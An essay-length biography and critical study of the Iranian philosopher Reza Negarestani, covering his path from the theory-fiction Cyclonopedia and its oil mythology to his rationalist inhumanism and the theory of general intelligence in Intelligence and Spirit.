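# Reza Negarestani: From Cyclonopedia to a Philosophy of General Intelligence

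## Career, publishers and teaching

Reza Negarestani (born 1977) is an Iranian philosopher and writer from Shiraz, best known for two very different books. *Cyclonopedia* (2008) is a work of theory-fiction, a form that presents theoretical ideas through invented characters, documents and plots, so that a reader cannot cleanly separate the argument from the story. *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) is a treatise of nearly 600 pages on what general intelligence is and how people might build it. Much of his work has appeared outside the usual academic channels, through the small British press Urbanomic and an online school, the New Centre for Research & Practice.

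### Shiraz and systems engineering

Most of the biographical information about Negarestani comes from his 2018 interview with Fabio Gironi, *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*. No independent account confirms what he told Gironi about his youth.

By that account, he grew up during the upheaval after the 1979 revolution and the Iran–Iraq war of 1980 to 1988, among people who queued for food coupons and had no time to think about the future. His weekly allowance was too small for toys or the theatre, but it covered books. During air raids and blackouts he heard Persian folklore, Russian science fiction and Dumas's adventure stories, and he decided early that he wanted to be a writer. The first philosophers he encountered were the Milesians, early Greek thinkers who speculated about what the cosmos is made of. Through high school he cared more for avant-garde poetry and regarded philosophy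 as an aid to it. That changed in the early 1990s, when he came across an English collection of Deleuze, Bataille, Barthes and Foucault.

Those around Negarestani expected him to study medicine, which, with engineering, was one of two respectable careers open to a promising student. He spent his last two school years reading philosophy books hidden between his science textbooks and did poorly in the entrance exam. He ended up studying systems engineering, which seemed to him the closest available subject to philosophy. Martin Heidegger had identified cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, as the metaphysics of the atomic age, and Negarestani took the remark as a research proposal. His training also influenced his writing. He says he wrote *Cyclonopedia* the way an engineer sets the initial state of a system and then lets it run.

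After the war, Iranian universities offered Negarestani little because they concentrated on Islamic theology. Small, disconnected groups circulated the philosophy he wanted, translating foreign books and passing them to trusted friends. When the internet reached Iran at the end of the 1990s, some of these readers discovered people abroad who were mixing philosophy with experimental fiction much as they were.

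### The online scene of the 2000s

They found, among other things, the legacy of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a 1990s collective around Nick Land and Sadie Plant that wrote theory-fiction about technology and capitalism. Land, a British philosopher, had developed a feverish style from the work of Gilles Deleuze. According to WorldCat's entry for *Fanged Noumena*, one label for it was "mad black deleuzianism", which readers later applied to Negarestani too. He borrowed the CCRU's habit of treating the internet as a place full of demons, avatars and puppets, and compared the internet to a video game's editing software, which lets a user alter the game's world.

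Speculative realism, a loose philosophical current of the late 2000s, came later. Its members wanted to think about reality apart from its relation to human beings. Some of the British members had studied with Land, so a reader who arrived through the CCRU was already close to the movement. Much of the discussion took place on blogs, so a writer in Iran could join with English and an internet connection, without a visa, a university library or a supervisor. Gironi remembers the blogs giving the same opening to people from other "intellectual peripheries", mostly outside the English-speaking countries.

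The phrase "online orgy of stupidity" circulated as a criticism of the philosophy blogs. Negarestani gives them a qualified defence, arguing that most people doing philosophy online were young and that young people put excitement before rigour. He thinks this excitement can lead to systematic thinking if older philosophers help, and he reserves his contempt for those who only mock. He also concedes that he and his friends had "naively thought every westerner is a philosopher".

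### The rumour that he did not exist

Gironi first heard Negarestani's name in 2009, spoken quietly among insiders, and dates his elusive period from 2003 to 2012. Negarestani was elusive in large part because he disliked publicity, travel restrictions on people from the Middle East kept him from appearing abroad, and he had reason to fear surveillance at home.

Negarestani wanted readers of *Cyclonopedia* to grow increasingly paranoid about who had written the book and whether it was a hoax. He began by turning himself into a character, and he planted clues online, some of them false. He told Gironi that it takes at least three years to turn an author into the puppet of his own fiction. His editor, Robin Mackay, then announced at a symposium that "Reza Negarestani does not exist!" Robin Mackay was the name under which Urbanomic's founder, Maya B. Kronic, published at the time, and some suspected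 that Mackay had invented the Iranian author as a marketing device.

It is hard to know how many people believed this, but Gironi says he would not be surprised if many did. He attributes the story's appeal partly to a kind of orientalist fascination among English-speaking graduate students with an unseen writer from Iran. The man he eventually met was thin, soft-spoken and more like a piano tutor.

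The mystery about Negarestani ended once he began appearing in public. In March 2011 faculty from Brooklyn College and the New School held a symposium on the novel, and the resulting volume, *Leper Creativity* (2012), includes a piece by Negarestani on the figure of the cyclone. On 18 November 2012 he gave a lecture at the Miguel Abreu Gallery in New York, which is recorded in Urbanomic's *Abducting the Outside* (2012). He had written his horror fiction some years earlier, and his subject was now a modern philosophy of the inhuman, with examples from mathematics and cognitive science.

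### Urbanomic and the main works

Kronic's press published Negarestani in its journal, *Collapse*, before it published his books. The journal ran philosophy alongside science, art and fiction. Glass Bead, a research platform that hosted Negarestani in New York in 2014, describes him as a regular collaborator on the journal, and he and Kronic co-edited its seventh volume. Another small publisher, re.press in Melbourne, published *Cyclonopedia*. The dates below for the later books follow the catalogue on Urbanomic's *Publications* page, except where noted.

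- 2008: *Cyclonopedia: Complicity with Anonymous Materials*. Negarestani says he began it around 2002 and needed almost three years, so the book was some three years old when it appeared and he had "moved on to different territories".
- 2011: *Collapse VII: Culinary Materialism*, edited with Mackay. Urbanomic now gives December 2012 for all of the first seven volumes, which cannot be their original dates.
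- 2012: *Chimerization*, an artwork with the composer Florian Hecker, shown at the dOCUMENTA (13) exhibition in Kassel. Negarestani went on to write librettos for a series of Hecker's albums on the same idea.
- 2014: *Torture Concrete*, a study of abstraction in the work of the French artist Jean-Luc Moulène. In the same year the essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" set out rationalist inhumanism, his thesis that taking reason seriously obliges us to keep revising what it means to be human, with no fixed human nature to protect.
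- 2018: *Intelligence and Spirit*, published jointly with Sequence Press in New York. Urbanomic dates it to September, Sequence Press' *Intelligence and Spirit* page to October.
- 2021: *Chronosis*, a comic made with Mackay and the artist Keith Tilford.

Old labels for Negarestani have persisted despite his change of direction. Charles University hosted his first lecture in Prague, on the programme of *Intelligence and Spirit*, but its report, *Looking back at Reza Negarestani's lecture*, still introduced him as a leading thinker of speculative realism.

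*Abducting the Outside*, a collection of Negarestani's writings from 2003 to 2018, would make the path between the two positions easier to follow, but it has been forthcoming for years. It is to begin with texts on horror, decay and cruelty, and Urbanomic's page for the book gives its length as 592 pages. Booksellers have listed different publication dates: 27 April 2021 (BookPine), 27 June 2023 (BiggerBooks), 16 July 2024 (Library Supply) and 15 July 2026 (the German shop lesen.de). These appear to be provisional dates that nobody corrected. In late August 2026, after the last of them had passed, Urbanomic still listed the book as forthcoming, without the month it gave for several other titles. The publisher is a more reliable source than the booksellers, and its listing suggests that the collection had not appeared by then.

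### Self-teaching and philosophy outside the university

Gironi uses "para-academic" for people with marginal or no university ties, often from the arts or mathematics, who meet online to do the kind of speculative philosophy that departments discourage. In 2018 he asked Negarestani, one of the most fashionable figures in this scene, what would stop admirers from writing "Negarestanian" word salads and the scene from becoming another tribe with its own jargon.

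Negarestani largely conceded the danger. He said the lack of constraints in para-academia worried him more than their abundance in academia, and admitted he had once been "facile" in treating academic rules as mere restrictions. He distinguished good rules from bad with a comparison from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. A house must meet certain requirements to stand up and shelter people. A builders' guild may add others, such as requiring every house to use a material over which the guild has a monopoly. Universities enforce both kinds. Philosophers who work outside them can drop the guild's rules, but must still find and apply the necessary ones for themselves.

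Negarestani also pointed to an unnamed Harvard University Press book on computation and culture that he said was full of false claims about computer science. One unnamed book is weak evidence about academic publishing in general, but it is enough to support his narrower point that vetting does not guarantee quality. The harder problem is how a self-taught philosopher, with no examiner or referee, can tell a real requirement from a professional custom. Negarestani offered no procedure for this, and said that para-academia needed a much longer conversation about money, organisation and the ethics of self-teaching.

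Negarestani describes the self-taught life as drudgery, like fighting on several fronts with the supply line cut, and says a good part of it consists of paying the bills. But he argues that autodidacts grow indifferent to intellectual fashion, see more clearly which constraints help them, and stay insecure enough to keep learning. He adds the condition "provided you have survived", which weakens his case more than he allows, because the benefits to those who came through are little evidence that self-teaching is a good bet for someone starting out.

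Negarestani traces his ideal of education to Ibn Tufayl and Ibn al-Nafis, medieval Islamic philosophers who wrote tales of a solitary person reasoning his way to knowledge of the world. He reads their tales as a claim about what thought can do when nobody sets arbitrary limits to it. He sees education in this sense as a collective project of cultivating minds that can govern themselves, and he wants politics to start from it.

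### The New Centre for Research & Practice

Negarestani has tried to practise this at The New Centre, which describes itself as a non-profit school whose certificates are meant to complement university study. The school is for people entering graduate school or moving from it into a profession. Its *Mohammad Salemy* page lists Salemy, a critic and curator, as a cofounder and its Organizer since 2014.

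The New Centre's rules supply some of the constraints that Negarestani found missing elsewhere. According to its *Become a Member & Help Create a Parallel Academia*, a certificate takes two years and ten seminar credits, at least four of them with the "Programmer" who heads the student's programme. Students must also publish a full-length essay in a reputable venue or complete a substantial project with a reputable institution, so someone outside the school has to accept the work. Student fees provide at least part of the school's funding. A recent four-session seminar cost 225 dollars, and private tutoring costs 160 dollars an hour. Successful scholarship applicants from the Global South can expect at least half off tuition.

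Negarestani's programme, Critical Philosophy, focuses on how the concepts of reason, thought and intelligence must change in light of artificial intelligence and automation. The New Centre's *Upcoming Seminars* page lists 22 seminars under his name, at least one every year from 2015 to 2026. The title of the first, "New Rationalism", fits the neorationalism he shares with Ray Brassier and others, which holds that thinkers understand and remake themselves by reasoning under shared norms. Later courses covered the mathematics of complexity, Plato, Kant, Hume and Freud, and scientific models and toys. Two were on the *Aufbau*, Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct the concepts of science from elementary experience. Since 2024 he has returned to Descartes and the radical Enlightenment. Land also taught there, giving five seminars between 2015 and 2017, before he and Negarestani quarrelled openly.

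He most likely still heads the Critical Philosophy programme at The New Centre. In March 2025, Urbanomic's *Reza Negarestani* page described him as "currently directing" it. The New Centre's *Scholarships Spring/Summer 2026* (2026) announced his teaching for the year and named two departing Programmers and several new ones; he was in neither group. In late November 2026, however, the school had no further seminar of his on its schedule.

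The latest course ran in August and September 2026 and returned to the self-taught heroes of the 2018 interview. According to the New Centre's page, *Tektologus Autodidactus* starts from Ibn Tufayl's islander and Ibn al-Nafis's *Theologus Autodidactus*, then turns to three modern novels about utopias: *Red Star* by Alexander Bogdanov, *The Dispossessed* by Ursula K. Le Guin and *The Foundation Pit* by Andrei Platonov. Students treat each imagined society as a model with inputs, update rules and costs, then alter its institutions in thought experiments to test whether it could withstand scarcity and conflict. Platonov's is the limiting case, because the workers on its building site keep digging and never build anything habitable.

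Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who proposed a general science of organisation called "tektology", was also central to a lecture Negarestani gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 8 December 2025. The abstract of *Modeling as Tektological Praxis* (Negarestani, 2025) starts from the fact that every model compresses what it represents. This compression sometimes makes explanation and control possible, but sometimes destroys the organisation on which anyone acting on the system depends. Negarestani proposed judging models by their fidelity to the target, by how well they transfer to other fields, and by "logical depth", which the seminar description explains as buried work and dependence on long chains of earlier decisions. The materials scientist W. Craig Carter and the artist Gediminas Urbonas joined him for the discussion.

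Negarestani drew a political conclusion in the lecture, arguing that a model gives universalism a practical basis if it can move between fields without losing the constraints that organise its target. He uses "universalism" to mean joining local viewpoints and conditions into a shared project without erasing their differences. He had defended the same idea to Gironi seven years earlier, and had praised Michael Weisberg's book on scientific modelling, which he set out to reconsider in the lecture.

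He now publishes his essays mainly in the New Centre's journal, which Salemy edits. They include polemics about Iran and the art world, and a reply to Land. In October 2026, TripleAmpersand Journal published *A Darkness unto Itself*, in which Negarestani considers how far *Intelligence and Spirit* still applies to the AI that companies have since built.

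## Cyclonopedia and the case for theory-fiction

*Cyclonopedia* begins as a travel story. Kristen Alvanson, a young American, flies to Istanbul to meet someone she knows only from the internet, whose name is a symbol she cannot pronounce. The acquaintance never appears, but under her hotel bed she finds a manuscript with the name Reza Negarestani handwritten on it. According to one reader's notes, *Reza Negarestani (2008) Cyclonopedia*, she searches for him online and finds a suggestion that he was invented.

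The manuscript opens on 11 March 2004 on a hidden website, the "laboratory" of a group called Hyperstition. The name is a CCRU word for fictions that make themselves real. The group's anonymous members, two of whom go by X and Z, are excited about the newly discovered notes of Hamid Parsani, a former archaeologist at Tehran University. In the chapter *Palaeopetrology*, Negarestani gives Parsani a biography. The Shah's secret police arrested him for spreading fake versions of Persian history, and after the revolution the university dismissed him for "insufficient scholarship". Around 1999 he disappeared with his team, came back obsessed with a relic, and later vanished for good. Former colleagues disagree about whether he had lost his mind or found something.

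The innermost layer is Parsani's notes, in which he traces everything back to oil. By the end he concludes, in the words of the blurb for *Cyclonopedia* (2008), that the Middle East "is a sentient entity". The acquaintance, the author and the archaeologist are all missing, and Alvanson observes that "everyone in this manuscript seems to disappear without a trace".

### Oil as a lubricant

The notes matter to the Hyperstition group because its attempt to explain the War on Terror has stalled. Its members have plenty of theories but no story to convey them. They start from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who used "war machine" to mean a nomadic way of organising that stands outside the state and does not have war as its purpose. X objects that the War on Terror does aim at war, or at least produces it, and that monotheism helps to drive it. The puzzle is how Western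 capitalism and militant Islam can sustain each other while each tries to destroy the other.

The group's answer is oil. In its account, the jihadist sees an idol in anything that stands upright and wants a flat desert where only God is left. The capitalist burns oil to feed limitless consumption. Both depend on oil and both end up scorching the ground, although each believes it is pursuing its own goal. X calls Bush and Bin Laden "petropolitical puppets". Oil acts as a lubricant between the two sides, letting them move against each other without joining.

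At this point the theory starts to need a plot. In a conventional story, time passes and events follow from what people want. Negarestani proposes that the flow of petroleum now shapes the order of events more than time does. If so, a story told through human motives will leave out what connects its events, and the omission will appear only as a gap, such as two enemies cooperating for no visible reason. He calls these gaps plot holes, and he uses the term "Hidden Writing" for treating each one as the entrance to another plot. In *Leper Creativity*, Anthony Sciscione quotes the rule behind it: "for every inconsistency on the surface, there is a subterranean consistency".

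The manuscript has holes of this kind. In one passage, Parsani describes Mahmi, a demon who betrays both of the sides it deals with in the service of an unknown mission. His sentence breaks off, and the next page is missing. Readers cannot tell whether someone removed the page or Negarestani is teasing them. If they read on, they infer a hidden purpose from a missing piece, as Parsani does with history.

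Parsani's relic, the Cross of Akht, gives the theory a physical form. It is a star with two handles, which on one silver model bear the names of Gog and Magog, the destructive peoples of the Quran, along with a reference to oil. Hinges let it fold into an upside-down T, and as it folds, scattered words join into a verse about Gog and Magog surging against one another. The group identifies the handles with the two sides in the War on Terror and takes the cross as the narrative device its project lacked. The theory makes the cross more than a curio. Without the cross and the missing man, though, the theory would be only the familiar observation that oil ties enemies together, and readers would have no gaps to practise on.

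The idea of oil as a lubricant is the best in the book, partly because a lubricant needs no intentions. But the chapter goes on to list eleven "avatars" of petroleum, and several of them plot. One is a chemical weapon that poisons capital. Another is the "devil's excrement", a phrase of the Venezuelan oil minister Juan Pablo Pérez Alfonzo, which conspires to tear societies apart. Giving petroleum a plan makes it a villain, the kind of character the theory was supposed to do without.

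The avatars also contradict each other about where oil comes from. In one, oil is the juice of ancient corpses. Another draws on the astrophysicist Thomas Gold's theory that oil wells up from deep inside the earth and may be close to inexhaustible. Geologists overwhelmingly reject this theory. A false theory can be useful in a novel, but it damages an account of energy politics. Here it leads to the suggestion that worrying about depletion is a quasi-religious myth.

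The design theorist Benjamin Bratton, also writing in *Leper Creativity*, calls the danger apophenia, the perception of meaningful patterns where there are none. He grants that people must imagine oil as an agent before they can picture a world without it, but he thinks such pictures cannot be separated from arbitrary prophecy. His criticism is a problem for the rule about subterranean consistency, because nothing could count against that rule if both a gap in the evidence and a missing explanation are taken to confirm it.

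### A machine for paranoia

Negarestani could reply that he wanted his readers to suffer from apophenia. He told Gironi that he started from twisted Persian fairy tales, politically charged folklore and the Middle East's constant unrest, and that his one priority was "constructing a sense of syncretism and paranoia". He regarded both paranoia and syncretism, the mixing of beliefs, as characteristic of the region today. His engineer's approach to the book served that aim.

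Negarestani argues for theory-fiction by distinguishing between simulating a condition and emulating it. A good novelist can simulate a paranoid society by describing its rumours and informers while the reader watches from safety. Negarestani wanted to emulate that condition by inventing mechanisms that would make the reader paranoid too. For example, he planted clues online, some of which led only to a joke or to nothing.

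This is a good but limited argument for theory-fiction. Someone who has spent a week on false leads about an Iranian author has learned something about paranoia that a definition would not have taught them. It is harder to show that this is the paranoia of the Middle East, because a graduate student in New York who suspects a hoax can close the book and does not have to worry about a police file. Negarestani also attributes the book's messiness both to his wish to reproduce the climate of the region and to his own "under-performance as a writer". Readers cannot tell which of these explains an incoherent page, so they could take any such page as a faithful depiction of the region.

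### Objects, decay and geotrauma

Negarestani made related arguments in shorter essays, without Parsani. *The Object*, written for the magazine *Bidoun*, begins with the buried relics of horror and fantasy, from the One Ring to Aladdin's lamp, which have minds of their own and turn the people who find them into puppets. Writers tend to give these relics names that sound Middle Eastern, a habit he calls "lumpen Orientalism", borrowing the novelist China Miéville's term. He uses the cliché to argue that the region and the relics, among which he counts oil, both resist the "fantasy of total access", the belief that humans can understand everything and, in its capitalist version, that anyone who can pay can have it.

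The argument is quicker to grasp and easier to doubt here than in the novel. A comparison with demons hides the reasons people have for resisting foreign markets or armies.

Another essay, "Undercover Softness" (2010), is about decay. For Negarestani, a rotting thing loses its shape while giving rise to new forms, and gets ever closer to zero without reaching it, rather than simply ceasing to exist. He explains this in terms of time. Living things carve out their own time from a cosmic time that is indifferent to them. Because their time depends on the cosmic one, they can never fully master it or shut it out. When something rots, the cosmic time it tried to keep out is already at work inside it.

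Geotrauma applies a similar idea to the planet. The CCRU attributed the theory to an invented professor, Daniel Barker, who held that the earth suffered a trauma when a crust closed over its molten core, and that everything since, including human back pain, is a symptom. In his half-fictional history of the theory in *Leper Creativity*, Robin Mackay credits Negarestani with two changes to it.

The first change concerns the sun. Land had drawn on the French writer Georges Bataille, who saw all life as a detour in the sun's squandering of its energy, and this made the sun the final horizon of everything on earth. Negarestani replies that the sun will die too, and that the earth belongs to a larger cosmic history in which the sun is a local episode. The second change is to the model of trauma. Freud pictured an organism growing a hard surface to protect itself from the energy outside. Negarestani,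 following the psychoanalyst Sándor Ferenczi, pictures a piece of the outside already lodged in the organism, which can neither expel nor absorb it. He calls this piece "the Insider", and in his essays on oil he describes petroleum as the earth's Insider.

### A novel or a work of metaphysics

The publisher's page for *Cyclonopedia* carries praise from Miéville, the philosophers Ray Brassier and Graham Harman, and the film director E. Elias Merhige. Publishers choose their endorsements, so the list is better evidence of the book's range of readers than of its quality. The reader who wrote the notes, however, got as far as the Cross of Akht before predicting "a slog", and complained that the account of Islam and capitalism resembled the "clash of civilizations" thesis. Coyne (2019), in *The twist of the pen*, observed that the main characters are oil, monotheism and geology, and found the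 narrative "a bit dry".

Academic interest came early, with a symposium on 11 March 2011. The resulting open-access volume, *Leper Creativity*, takes its title from Parsani's name for his chronic illness. Two of its contributors, Kate Marshall and Ben Woodard, disagree about what kind of book *Cyclonopedia* is.

Marshall treats *Cyclonopedia* as a novel, knowing that this is perverse. Negarestani's manuscript comes with instructions to distort and continue the text, but she analyses it with the ordinary tools of literary study. Narrative theorists distinguish who speaks in a story from who sees. In *Cyclonopedia*, Marshall argues, petroleum does both, looking up from below. She notes that the title of a related piece from 2010 describes a science fiction of the earth "as Narrated from a Nethermost Point of View", which gives a viewpoint but no narrator. On her reading, Negarestani's achievement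 is a technique for telling a story from a position that no person occupies, and other writers could use it. She also suggests in passing that the label "theory-fiction" may be redundant.

Woodard asserts that the book is "at its core a metaphysical text" about becoming, the idea that processes are more basic than things. Philosophers who hold this view have to explain why a world in flux contains separate things. Woodard finds an answer in Negarestani's account of decay, in which things are porous from the start and take shape within the process that is breaking them down. He compares this account with that of F. W. J. Schelling, for whom individual things arise where a negative force interrupts a positive one. He contrasts it with that of Quentin Meillassoux, who argues that only contingency is necessary but, in Woodard's view, never explains how anything takes material form.

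How far Negarestani has to answer for his characters' beliefs depends on whether Marshall or Woodard is right. If Marshall is right, Gold's geology and the contradictory avatars are not faults, but nobody should cite the book as evidence about oil or the nature of things. If Woodard is right, the ideas have to be defensible without the relic and the lost page, and some of them are not. Woodard credits Negarestani with ideas that in the book belong to Parsani and the Hyperstition group, and supports them with the essay on decay and private correspondence.

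Marshall's reading explains more of the text of *Cyclonopedia*, and Negarestani's recollection supports it, since he told Gironi that he imagined the book "more as a fiction". Woodard's reading suits "Undercover Softness" better, because Negarestani speaks for himself there.

Later scholars have often drawn concepts from the book. Richert (2023) takes up geotrauma in *Penser le Cthulhucène et son géotraumatisme*, and Piatkowski writes in *War of the Worlds* about a "geologic consciousness" that works through the extraction and consumption of oil.

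### The exotic author and his verdict

Gironi saw an orientalist fascination in early readers, which raises the objection that the book owed some of its fame to an exotic image of its author. Gironi compares the early Negarestani to Abdul Alhazred, the "mad Arab" whom H. P. Lovecraft invented as the author of a forbidden book. Mackay, Negarestani's own editor, also supports the suspicion, with a joke that works because it describes this appeal accurately. In Mackay's essay, a secret committee designs Negarestani for the "widest possible target market", decides that he should be an outsider, "exotic, even", and plans to blame his absences on visa problems.

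Nick Land's preface *Other Endings*, which was never printed in the book, contains an early reply. TripleAmpersand Journal published the full text in May 2024, although the book's publisher had already used a few lines as an endorsement. Land writes that Negarestani "disdains the platform of 'the Other'" and asks for no deference as a representative of his culture or as a victim. In a deliberately crude formula, Land says that Islam is to Negarestani what Marxism is to Bataille, a total system that has anticipated everything, which the writer takes for granted and is interested only in exceeding. He therefore calls the writings "hyper-Islamic" rather than Islamist or anti-Islamic. Land praises Negarestani for refusing the role of exotic figure but also promotes him as one, introducing him as a "tourist in hell" with a can of gasoline and promising Western readers relief from the pieties of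 the age.

A better reply comes from *Dust, Oil, and Swarm-Selves* (2020), a paper that uses *Cyclonopedia* as an alternative to Western theories of Middle Eastern identity. If scholars can use the book this way long after its author came out of hiding, its interest does not depend on the mystery. The objection still explains much of the early excitement, but it applies to how people received the book and leaves open how good the book is.

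In 2018 Negarestani told Gironi that he detested talking about *Cyclonopedia*, that it felt like the work of a different person, and that in hindsight it "fails to perform and reach the level of its ambitions". He criticises the execution but does not disown the aim, and he has continued to write short experimental fiction. He no longer assumes that such writing can go anywhere, and now thinks it needs "specific parameters and contexts".

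## Reason, the inhuman and the construction of general intelligence

In *Cyclonopedia*, oil acts on people from outside and undermines their belief that they direct history. By 2014 Negarestani had given this unsettling role to reason, which people themselves exercise. "The Labor of the Inhuman", a two-part essay for *e-flux journal*, argues that anyone who takes being human seriously will end up revising what "human" means. *Intelligence and Spirit* extends the argument to machines and examines what an artificial mind would need to take part in the same revision.

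### Humanity as a commitment

Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, starts by distinguishing sentience from sapience. Sentient creatures sense and respond, while sapient ones can also make claims, give reasons for them and revise them. Monkeys that scatter at an alarm call respond reliably to a signal, whereas a person who shouts "fire" makes a claim that others can challenge and that implies further claims. Following Sellars and the American philosopher Robert Brandom, Negarestani calls this activity the game of giving and asking for reasons. Its players can make mistakes, and there is no referee to correct them. The game takes place in the "space of reasons", the web of claims and justifications.

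Sapient creatures differ from others in what they can do, whatever they are made of. This definition therefore allows a machine to acquire sapience, even though biology may explain how sapience arose.

Negarestani takes from Brandom the view that someone who commits to a claim also commits to whatever follows from it, whether or not they foresaw it. To take an example Negarestani does not use, most of the men who declared in 1776 that all men are created equal did not intend to abolish slavery or give women the vote. Later generations could still hold the country to those conclusions, and in doing so they changed what "all men" meant.

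Negarestani describes this kind of inference as "non-monotonic". In ordinary deduction, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds another. In non-monotonic reasoning, the new premise can overturn the conclusion, as when a doctor drops a diagnosis after a further test. If people work out what humanity commits them to by this kind of reasoning, nobody can deduce the result in advance.

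The argument then has four steps:

1. What distinguishes humans is their ability to enter the space of reasons.
2. To commit oneself to humanity is therefore to accept the authority of reasons.
3. Only more reasoning can assess or correct reasoning, so no tradition or supposed fact of nature can limit it beforehand.
4. Every picture of the human is open to revision, including the one that people held when they made the commitment.

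In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, Negarestani (2014) borrows Michel Foucault's image of man as a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. In his version, reason is the tide that erases the face, and each new portrait has fewer familiar features than the last, until one may wonder whether "human" is still a useful name for it. He calls this process inhumanism and insists that it is humanism carried through to its consequences.

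Negarestani overstates the third step. Even if only reasoning can correct reasoning, that does not make reason a force with a programme "over which human has no hold". People do the revising, and they may find good reasons to keep some features of the human, such as a special attachment to their own children. The argument shows that no feature of the human is exempt from review, but not how much will survive it.

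### Against a fixed human nature

Negarestani (2022) condenses the essay in *The Inhuman (shortened version)* and gives his clearest account of his opponents. He argues that traditional humanists and antihumanists share a mistake. These humanists believe in a fixed human essence, whether biological or God-given, and infer from it how people ought to live. Antihumanists use science or metaphysics to deflate that essence, and also draw conclusions about how people ought to live. Both groups rely on reasons and norms but leave them out of their account of what a human is, so antihumanists who disprove the essence refute only a bad definition of the human.

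Posthumanists want to move beyond the human altogether. *Reengineering Philosophy*, edited from Negarestani and Mackay's conversation at the 2018 launch of *Intelligence and Spirit*, discusses why this fails. Negarestani complains that posthumanists first accept a fixed idea of the human and then escape it by imagining "sentient lava lamps" and "intelligent spuds". He told Gironi that much posthumanism is conservative humanism in another form, because its followers are willing to imagine aliens and superintelligences but not a different world for humans.

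On Negarestani's view, "human" becomes a title that can pass to any animal or machine capable of rational authority and responsibility. Dare, in *The Upper Ontology of the World*, asks who or what then counts as human. Infants cannot yet give reasons, but Negarestani can include them because adults bring them up to do so. People with severe cognitive disabilities may never reach that point, and inhumanism does not supply the other ground they need for their claims on the rest of us. Negarestani says he now has "some critical objections" to the condensed version but does not say there what they are.

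### What one must do to count as reasoning

The second part of the 2014 essay connects this to artificial intelligence through functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does and how its activities are organised, so minds could be made of different materials. Negarestani's version breaks reasoning down into simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning. Classical AI researchers tried to write down the rules of thought as explicit symbols, which he thinks is the wrong place to start. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that if following a rule always required another rule for applying it, nobody could begin. Know-how must come first, and people state the rules it contains only later.

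If reasoning can be broken down into simpler abilities in this way, a machine could acquire those abilities and build the complex ones out of them. Negarestani calls this the automation of reason. He warns that anyone who rejects functionalism completely must believe that thought contains something mystical that nobody could construct. But a critic could reject functionalism without believing this, for example by holding that thinking depends on the chemistry of living bodies, which scientists could test.

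### Why a mind needs company

*Intelligence and Spirit* develops this sketch at length. Le (2019), in *Spirit in the Crypt*, names Sellars, Brandom and Hegel as the book's primary influences. Hegel contributes the concept of Geist, mind or spirit understood as existing only in a community whose members hold one another to reasons.

The book starts from the claim that mind "is only what it does", which Moynihan (2019) quotes in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a long and sympathetic review article. Negarestani must then say which activities matter. Many animals and programs recognise patterns and solve problems, but he ranks these "intelligent behaviours" below mind because a mind also uses concepts to organise what it perceives. Someone who judges that a thing is blue is committed to its being coloured and not red, whereas a sensor that prints "blue" in response to light of a certain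 wavelength has no such commitments.

Concepts also make error possible. Moynihan explains that no record of behaviour, however long, can account for this, because a rule covers cases that never arise and what a speaker ought to say does not depend on what the speaker has said. The record includes mistakes, but nothing in it identifies them as mistakes. For Negarestani, speakers identify mistakes by holding one another to account in a shared language. He concludes that general intelligence will probably require a system of many agents, in which others correct a newcomer as it grows up.

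The step from error to community is doubtful. Ibn Tufayl's islander forms concepts with nobody to correct him. Negarestani could reply that a thinker with no outside check cannot tell being right from seeming right, and that the islander owes his concepts to an author who already had a language. But the world also provides some checks, since a badly made trap catches nothing. The argument makes a community the most likely source of concepts but does not prove that it is the only one.

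### Intelligence and the intelligible

Moynihan identifies the "necessary link" between intelligence and the intelligible as the book's central axiom. Negarestani means that nobody can meaningfully call something intelligent without some idea of what it makes sense of and by what standards it succeeds. These standards include more than scientific ones, since he holds that intelligibility can be theoretical (concerning facts), practical (concerning action) or axiological (concerning values). An intelligence grows by making more of the world intelligible in all of these ways, and in doing so comes to understand and remake itself.

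Negarestani uses the axiom against talk of minds beyond all comprehension. He argues that people who throw out the standards of reasoning fill the gap with their own prejudices, so that their superintelligence becomes a distorted portrait of themselves, like the picture of Dorian Gray, rather than something alien. This is a good criticism of much speculation about AI, but the axiom is weaker as a limit on what could exist. It concerns what we need in order to recognise an intelligence, and a system that nobody could recognise as intelligent might still outmanoeuvre everyone.

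Negarestani also sees a danger in his own method, because people who identify intelligence by analogy with human reasoning may be projecting their own image onto the universe. He thinks AI researchers have neglected this problem and that philosophers since Kant have at least learned how to pose it. Kant asked what conditions experience requires. In Negarestani's reading, Hegel went further by questioning whether those conditions were fixed.

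At the launch, Mackay asked what had become of the unconscious, which had been so important in *Cyclonopedia*. Negarestani answered that people cannot coherently claim that a hidden force controls all their thinking, because such a force would also control their standards for judging that claim. He prefers Ferenczi's approach, in which a mature mind treats the unconscious as a hypothesis about its own limits. His answer also counts against Parsani's theory of oil.

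### The education of Kanzi

Negarestani investigates what a mind requires by imagining a simple automaton and adding capacities to it. He names it Kanzi, after a bonobo that learned to use an artificial language. Moynihan writes that the real Kanzi, when near a fire, signed for a stick and a marshmallow and made himself a dessert.

In Mackay's summary, the automaton begins with rudimentary sensors. It then needs to be able to orient itself in space, communicate with other automata and orient itself in time. Moynihan describes a broader division between causal and structural equipment, which comes first, and abilities that depend on language. Linguistic rules turn a stream of sound into stable, repeatable units. These units acquire relations to one another, and they can be about things in the world only through those relations.

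Negarestani also sets out a curriculum for the young machine, Kanzi, developing Alan Turing's idea of a child machine that people would educate. He calls it a CHILD, the philosopher Jay Rosenberg's acronym for "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree". He places modal vocabulary, words such as "could" and "must", near the base of the curriculum. With these words, Kanzi can consider what would happen if things were different and understand that a rule covers more than the cases it has met. Eventually it can distinguish the world from its own view of the world and think of itself as an "I" that belongs to a "we". Negarestani marks its maturity by having it toast a marshmallow under the stars, over a fire it has made.

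Negarestani intends the formal tools to show that answering to others can be a form of computation. A textbook algorithm takes an input, runs without interruption and returns an output. In the interactive model he favours, a system keeps exchanging moves with its environment. He describes these exchanges as games of refutation, in which each agent's move limits what the other may do next. He borrows the term "harness" for these limits, because a harness both restrains a horse and puts its strength to use. The model gives engineers something more definite to work with than the phrase "space of reasons", but it does not show that a system that is good at such games understands what it is saying.

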